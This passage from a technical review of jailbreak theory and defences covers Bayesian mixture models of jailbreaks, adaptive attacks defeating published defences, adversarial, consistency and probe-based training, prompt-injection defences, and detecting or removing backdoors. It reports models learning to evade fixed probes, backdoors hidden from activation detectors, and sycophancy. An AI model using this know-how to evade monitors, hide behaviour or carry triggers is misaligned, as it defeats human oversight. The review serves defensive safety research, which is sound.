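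Other protections look similarly modest in this theory. If the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the best behaved, this adds a log 100 term to the formula, which increases the result by about 4.6/β. An operator's standing instructions help in proportion to their length, because each well-behaved sentence is evidence against the bad component. The model's own replies in a conversation help in the same way, so an attacker who uses a conversation needs more text in total than one who uses a single long prompt.

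The theory also gives a reason to expect the pattern in the worked example. If training changes only a, training and the prompt each add a constant to the log-odds, so they don't interact on that scale. But the same two additions can raise the probability from 2 percent to 75 percent when either alone would raise it only to 20 percent. An interaction in log-odds would appear if training also changed β, so that each sentence of the prompt shifted the log-odds more. PoisonedAlign could be an example, since it seems to make the model give more weight to an injected instruction, but nobody has estimated β for it.

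Wolf and colleagues conjecture that ordinary safety training may increase β. They estimated β to be about five times as large in a safety-trained Llama 2 model as in the pretrained version. If training cut a from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ and also made β five times larger, log(1/a) / β would fall to three-fifths of its original value. The trained model would misbehave less without a prompt, but a shorter prompt could make it misbehave. Their evidence comes from two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, neither of which is much like helping with a dangerous request.

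### Evidence for the mixture

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. When they filled the prompt with text from this copy, the original model's behaviour moved towards the copy's within a few sentences. The fitted value of log(1/a) / β was about 3 sentences, close to the prompt length that worked in practice. This agrees with the theory, but a model with no separate bad component would also behave this way if it imitated whatever was in its prompt.

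Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested more directly whether effects add up in log-odds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and also steered its activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

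b + c × m + g × Nᵏ,

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b, c, g and k are constants fitted to the results. The formula has no term for an interaction, but its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Near the tipping point, a small change in steering or a few more examples caused a sudden shift in behaviour.

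Steering is only a substitute for training, and the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights and answered yes-or-no questions about attitudes. Steering also worked only within a limited range of strengths and had no clear effect on some other models. Still, this test is the closest thing to a measured four-cell comparison across many strengths of both changes, and it supports the view that their effects add in log-odds.

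The results differ from the simple version of the mixture theory because the exponent k is less than 1, so each new example adds less evidence than the one before. If k were 0.5, tripling log(1/a) would require nine times as many examples, not three. Safety training would then give considerably more protection against long prompts than the theorem suggests. Wolf and colleagues allow for diminishing evidence in an appendix, but their main formula assumes that β never falls below a fixed level.

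*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety training changes only the starting weight on unsafe behaviour. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with increasing numbers of unsafe examples. The tuned model started with a lower weight, but enough examples brought the unsafe behaviour back, and the model's ability to pick it up from examples seemed intact. The theory predicts this result if training lowers the starting weight *a* without removing the bad component.

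Their other results weaken that conclusion. Three non-Bayesian formulas fitted the behaviour of seven real models about as well as the Bayesian one, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian formula. In toy models, DPO changed both the starting weights and what the models had learned about every behaviour, including the one it was supposed to favour. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

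There is also evidence for something like a bad component inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in a model's activations that responds strongly to persona jailbreaks, which give the assistant a new personality. When a persona jailbreak was compared with another kind of jailbreak, the feature was stronger on the persona jailbreak 93 percent of the time. This suggests that the mixture may describe persona jailbreaks better than ones that rely on, for example, an unfamiliar language.

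### Objections to the theory

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so assuming a mixture adds almost no restriction. The theorem depends on two stronger assumptions, that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's text however long the prompt becomes.

The second assumption may fail for a model trained to expect hostile users. Safety training includes many conversations in which a user writes something harmful and the assistant refuses. A good component trained on these conversations also gives hostile prompts a reasonable probability, so such a prompt is only weak evidence for the bad component. β is then small, and an attack needs a much longer prompt. Experiments are needed to determine whether safety training makes β larger or smaller, because the estimate from Llama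 2 is too narrow to answer this.

The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient but may not be necessary. An optimised prompt, such as one from GCG, might work with far fewer words, so an attacker may not need a long prompt even when a is low. The theorem also doesn't give an attacker without access to the bad component a way to find a prompt that works, although the experiment with the fine-tuned copy suggests that a stand-in can be enough. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes. A useful answer to a dangerous request is usually much longer, and a model that starts badly may still return to behaving well.

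The mixture is one of several ways to model jailbreaks, and other theories make different assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024), for example, divides each prompt into a concept and a query, which is the instruction to expand on that concept. It assumes that for plausible prompts, the concept determines a small set of possible explanations.

Finally, the theorem applies only if a is greater than zero. Training that only makes bad behaviour rare leaves a above zero, and it is hard to see how a developer could verify that a is exactly zero. But the argument concerns a model's behaviour rather than the information in its weights, so it does not undermine the protection from filtering dangerous facts out of pretraining data.

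## Training and testing that reduce susceptibility

Wolf and colleagues' theory gives reasons to doubt that training can make a model fully secure, but it doesn't predict how much a particular method helps. Researchers have to attack the trained model to find that out, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. A defence may stop every jailbreak in a fixed collection and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that specific defence. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

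### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer searches for attacks on the model while training it, then trains it to refuse them. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average over requests x of [max over attacks a of L(θ, x, a)] + λ × L_ordinary(θ),

where L is the loss on a refusal when attack a disguises request x. The second term keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts, and λ sets its importance. In practice, the maximum covers only the attacks that the search can find, so the protection may not extend to other kinds.

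In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used GCG to search for attack prompts during training. GCG then succeeded about 6 percent of the time against their model, compared with about 30 percent against Llama 2's chat models. The improvement was smaller against attacks that rewrite a request in ordinary language, and the model did somewhat worse on a test of general conversation. Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues altered the model's activations during training instead of searching for prompts. This protected better against jailbreaks and took far less computation. It also weakened backdoors whose triggers the trainers didn't know, although the trainers needed examples of the unwanted behaviour.

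*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to identify prompts that were unfamiliar to a model. This tool describes the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Unfamiliar prompts activated more features, and their activations were harder to describe accurately. The same was true of successful jailbreaks, and the team used this to guide fine-tuning against them. A simpler test gives the approach some support: a tiny model learned to handle misspelled text better from the least familiar examples than from the most familiar ones. An adaptive attacker could search for jailbreaks that look familiar on this measure.

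### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a disguised request the same way it answers the plain version. The simple method records the model's refusals of plain requests, then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to refuse the disguised versions in the same way. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on answers it writes during training.

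The model being trained, the student, sees a disguised request x̃ and writes an answer y. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain request x and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. For each token, the difference is

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

and training reduces its average. Suppose the student starts to comply, with a first token that it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. Then δ is about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student happens to start with a refusal that it gives 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.95, δ is about −1.2, and training makes the refusal more likely.

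Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using reinforcement learning to reward successful jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, no defence | Fixed, SFT version | Fixed, on-policy | Adaptive, SFT version | Adaptive, on-policy |
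|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0 | 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

The adaptive attacker succeeded against the undefended models 97 percent of the time on average. The on-policy method's advantage over SFT is clear only for Qwen3-4B, since the gap for Qwen3-8B is about three requests. The paper is inconsistent about the SFT version. According to the abstract, it stopped 87 percent of adaptive attacks, but according to the introduction, 87 percent of them succeeded. The table follows the detailed results, in which the average success rate is about 5 percent.

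These are strong results for an adaptive test, but the attacker learned from its successes, so it had little to learn from when a model refused nearly everything from the start. An attacker that used GCG or had more training might do better. The test requests also came from the same benchmark as the training requests.

The on-policy method preserved much of gpt-oss-20b's ability, though apparently not all of it, while the SFT version reduced the model to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did relatively little damage to its safety.

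The same method nearly halved sycophancy, from 15.4 to 8.1 percent of answers, compared with 11.2 percent for SFT. But the teacher has to behave well on the plain request. If earlier fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, consistency training will copy that weakness.

### Training against probes

Instead of judging what a model writes, a developer can train on its activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), published in September, did this with probes that detect harmful answers. A linear probe gives each token a score

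z = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w and b are the probe's own weights, and a positive score means harmful. The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z), so a score of 2 gives a loss of 3 and any score of −1 or below gives none. A KL penalty limits changes on ordinary prompts.

The team started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused. The models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe. The probe loss fell to zero, but the answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the team kept updating the probe to follow the model's changing activations. The team selected versions that kept at least 95 percent of the original score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

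The trained models explicitly refused in at most 1 percent of their responses to harmful requests. More often, they changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe only penalises harmful answers and doesn't teach the model what a good response would be. The capability tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure how often innocent users would get such responses.

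The method gave better protection than DPO when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. That is plausible because the probe loss applies to every token, whereas ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few. Against GCG attacks, DPO did best on Llama and the updated probes did best on Mistral. These tests used only 40 harmful requests, and none of the attacks targeted the probes. The researchers cite earlier work in which attacks optimised against such defences bypassed them.

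Training against a detector could also teach a model to hide harmful content from later detectors. Here, new linear probes separated harmful from harmless answers about as well after training as before. The AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, was 0.88 to 0.89 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 after.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection requires different training, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. In 2024, Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced SecAlign, which uses DPO on inputs where a document contains an injected instruction. The preferred answer does the user's task, and the rejected answer follows the injected instruction. Shao and colleagues' poisoned pairs used the opposite preference, so the same kind of training can make a model either more or less vulnerable. SecAlign also reserves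 special markers to separate the user's instruction from the data, and software removes any copies of them from the data so an attacker can't forge them.

Chen and colleagues had earlier tried SFT on similar inputs, in a method called StruQ. DPO worked better, probably because it explicitly makes the wrong answer less likely. SecAlign reduced the success rates of various injections to below 10 percent, including some far more sophisticated than those in training. The model lost little general usefulness. In 2025, the researchers released Meta SecAlign, which applies a revised version of the method to open models with up to 70 billion weights.

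Adaptive attacks were much more successful. Nishit Pandya and colleagues used knowledge of how the models direct attention within a prompt, and reached success rates of up to 70 percent against SecAlign and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues also included StruQ and Meta SecAlign among the 12 defences they attacked. This kind of training therefore makes injection harder but doesn't make it safe to give an agent unrestricted access to valuable accounts.

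It may also cause failures similar to wrongful refusal. A model trained too broadly to ignore instructions in documents would fail when a user asks it to follow the installation steps in a file, and a general test of usefulness might not include such a task.

### Which protections survive later fine-tuning

Han and colleagues tested their models right after the defensive training, as did the probe researchers, so their main results don't measure how much protection would remain after a customer's own fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken ordinary refusal training, so there is little reason to assume, without testing, that the protection from these methods would last.

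A developer can train for durability directly. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that the safeguard would still work afterwards. If F(θ) is the model that results from fine-tuning weights θ, the aim is to minimise

average over simulated runs F of L_safe(F(θ)) + λ × L_ordinary(θ).

They reported that their safeguards resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But like adversarial training, the method prepares the model only for the attacks simulated during training. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined several safeguards claimed to be durable and found them more fragile than the original tests had suggested.

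Removing knowledge after pretraining is also hard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. Hidden knowledge is easier to bring back than knowledge a model never had, as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking. People with access to the weights can also deliberately remove safeguards. In a small study of such removal, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found that training that teaches only refusal was the most fragile and that combined safety signals in pretraining held up better.

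Filtering precise dangerous facts out of pretraining data is the best-supported durable protection, but it helps only with requests that need those facts. Adding safety text at the end of pretraining also reduced the erosion of refusal, but only slightly in models with long training histories. To maintain refusal, repeating safety training after every round of fine-tuning is probably more dependable than expecting the original safety training to last. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 50 or fewer safety examples were enough to restore refusal, at least for plain requests.

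### Why a clean evaluation is weak evidence

Someone who downloads a model may know little about its training and usually can't repeat it. A good score on a standard safety test shows how the model behaves on prompts like those in the test, but a hidden trigger may never appear in those prompts.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts. A test with 10,000 such prompts has a chance of

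1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

of including it. A model with this backdoor would therefore pass about 99 percent of the time. If a buyer thought there was a 5 percent chance of a backdoor before the test and the model passed, the chance would fall only to about 4.95 percent, even if a clean model always passes.

Ordinary capability tests are also poor at revealing backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 percent of those of matching clean models. Truthfulness scores shifted by up to 10 percent in some cases, but a buyer would need a clean version of the same model to notice the change, and buyers seldom have one.

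Testers are more likely to find misalignment if their prompts resemble the suspected training context. GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on plain questions but was often misaligned in a code-like format. Tests of a coding agent should therefore include code, file paths, tool outputs and the operator's real system prompt. A developer comparing two training methods also needs several training runs of each, because comparing only one checkpoint per method often ranks them in the wrong order.

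### Searching for an unknown trigger

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a defender could find a trigger planted in a model. The defender had the model's weights and knew what behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Automatic prompt searches, including GCG, never found the trigger and instead found general jailbreaks.

A simpler search worked better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the team had put the trigger in the list of candidates, which a real defender couldn't do. A defender could try every token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, but at 150 prompts each, that would take about 19 million responses, and trying every pair of tokens would take about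 2.5 trillion.

A high success rate also doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. In one poisoned Llama model, half of the other candidates succeeded at least 53 percent of the time, and in a poisoned Qwen model the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the weights and the behaviour. If σ is that strength, they calculated

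ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it.

Planted triggers usually reduced ρ to 0.80 or below, while most general jailbreaks did not. The method section gives a cutoff of 0.70, but the results use 0.80, so the rule needs testing on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find, because related ideas can also activate the backdoor. After a model was trained with various phrases for one American president as the trigger, the names of two others also worked, with success rates of up to 97 percent. A tester might therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. It is harder to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's activations, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

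An operator can watch for inputs that the model processes unusually during deployment, instead of finding the trigger beforehand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection on several backdoored language models, including one trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations. Those detectors performed close to chance in some of the same tests. However, the backdoors produced a fixed hostile phrase, so the results may not extend to subtler behaviour.

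### Checking the data and the parent model

Auditing a fine-tuned model is considerably easier when the auditor knows its parent model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method that looks for behaviours added by fine-tuning when the base model is available, without needing any of the fine-tuning data. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with their counterparts in the base models. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with deliberately planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

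Naming the parent model gives every customer a better chance of detecting tampering. It also helps attackers, but keeping the name secret would not stop a strong attack. Disclosing the last part of the pretraining data would also help, since that text had a large effect on how much refusals eroded in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

When the data is available, reading the examples one at a time isn't enough. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes cases where a student model inherited a trait even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed it. Their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait in a test that used poisoned and clean datasets. This was a favourable setting, since an auditor of a new dataset may have no clean version to compare it with.

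A dataset's effect can also depend on the other data used in training. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, training on outdated bird names had little effect until the researchers added clean examples, so an auditor who trained a small model on the poisoned part alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless. A better check is to train on the combination the developer intends to use, then retrain with one dataset left out at a time and test each model. With 10 datasets, this takes 11 training runs, plus any repeat runs to measure random variation.

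### Predicting susceptibility from ordinary behaviour

Testing every new version of a model against thousands of jailbreaks is expensive. In May 2026, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, asked whether a few answers could predict the result. They had full results for 79 models on 2,622 prompts. For a new model, they collected answers to m of the prompts and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models i and k is

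D = √[(1/m) × Σ |μᵢⱼ − μₖⱼ|²],

where μᵢⱼ is the average list of numbers for model i's answers to prompt j. They then predicted a new model's susceptibility from that of the models closest to it.

Combining this prediction with the success rate on the same prompts identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94 using 50 prompts and 0.84 using 10, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Comparison with other models helped most when there were very few prompts. With 50, it reduced the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points relative to counting successful attacks. The reported 98 percent saving is therefore possible mostly because 50 random prompts already give a fair estimate of an average.

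More surprisingly, answers to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. The training that makes models vulnerable may therefore also affect how they answer harmless prompts. But a model's developer, size and age could produce the same correlation even if those answers have no direct link to its vulnerability.

The method predicts success on a fixed set of attacks, so it can't distinguish a model with a rare backdoor from its clean relatives if the model behaves normally without its trigger. In a second experiment, attack success rates for one small Gemma model ranged from 22 to 80 percent across 100 system prompts, so a result for the bare model may be a poor guide to a finished product's susceptibility.

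Helm and colleagues also used the distances to choose an example refusal to place before the user's prompt as a defence. Examples chosen for a similar model reduced attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for examples chosen for another model from the same developer. When a language model judged whether attacks succeeded, the difference was under one point. However, when models used the examples that worked best for them, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73 to 41 percent.

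### Switching a backdoor off

An operator who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger might try to disable the backdoor by removing parts of the network. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens), the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusal fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models also lost about a quarter of their general knowledge score. Backdoors that changed the tone of an answer were harder to remove, and some became stronger when the team removed 90 percent of the network.

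Further training can also help, but it too has a drawback. One version of the method in *BackFlush* (2026) reduced how often triggers worked from 95–99 percent to 1–4 percent, but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Steering might be gentler, since it shifts the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe built from a few general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether the same kind of direction could switch backdoors off. They steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights along a direction built from six of those questions, but it worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole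 family of models without breaking them.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an operator who knew the trigger could simply block the trigger instead. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so an operator would need to read the steered model's written answers.

A direction that reveals a behaviour may not control it. Its effect can also change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) steered a model towards four different tasks by changing only how strongly a single direction was applied. An operator therefore can't assume that pushing harder along a "danger" direction will produce more of the same effect.
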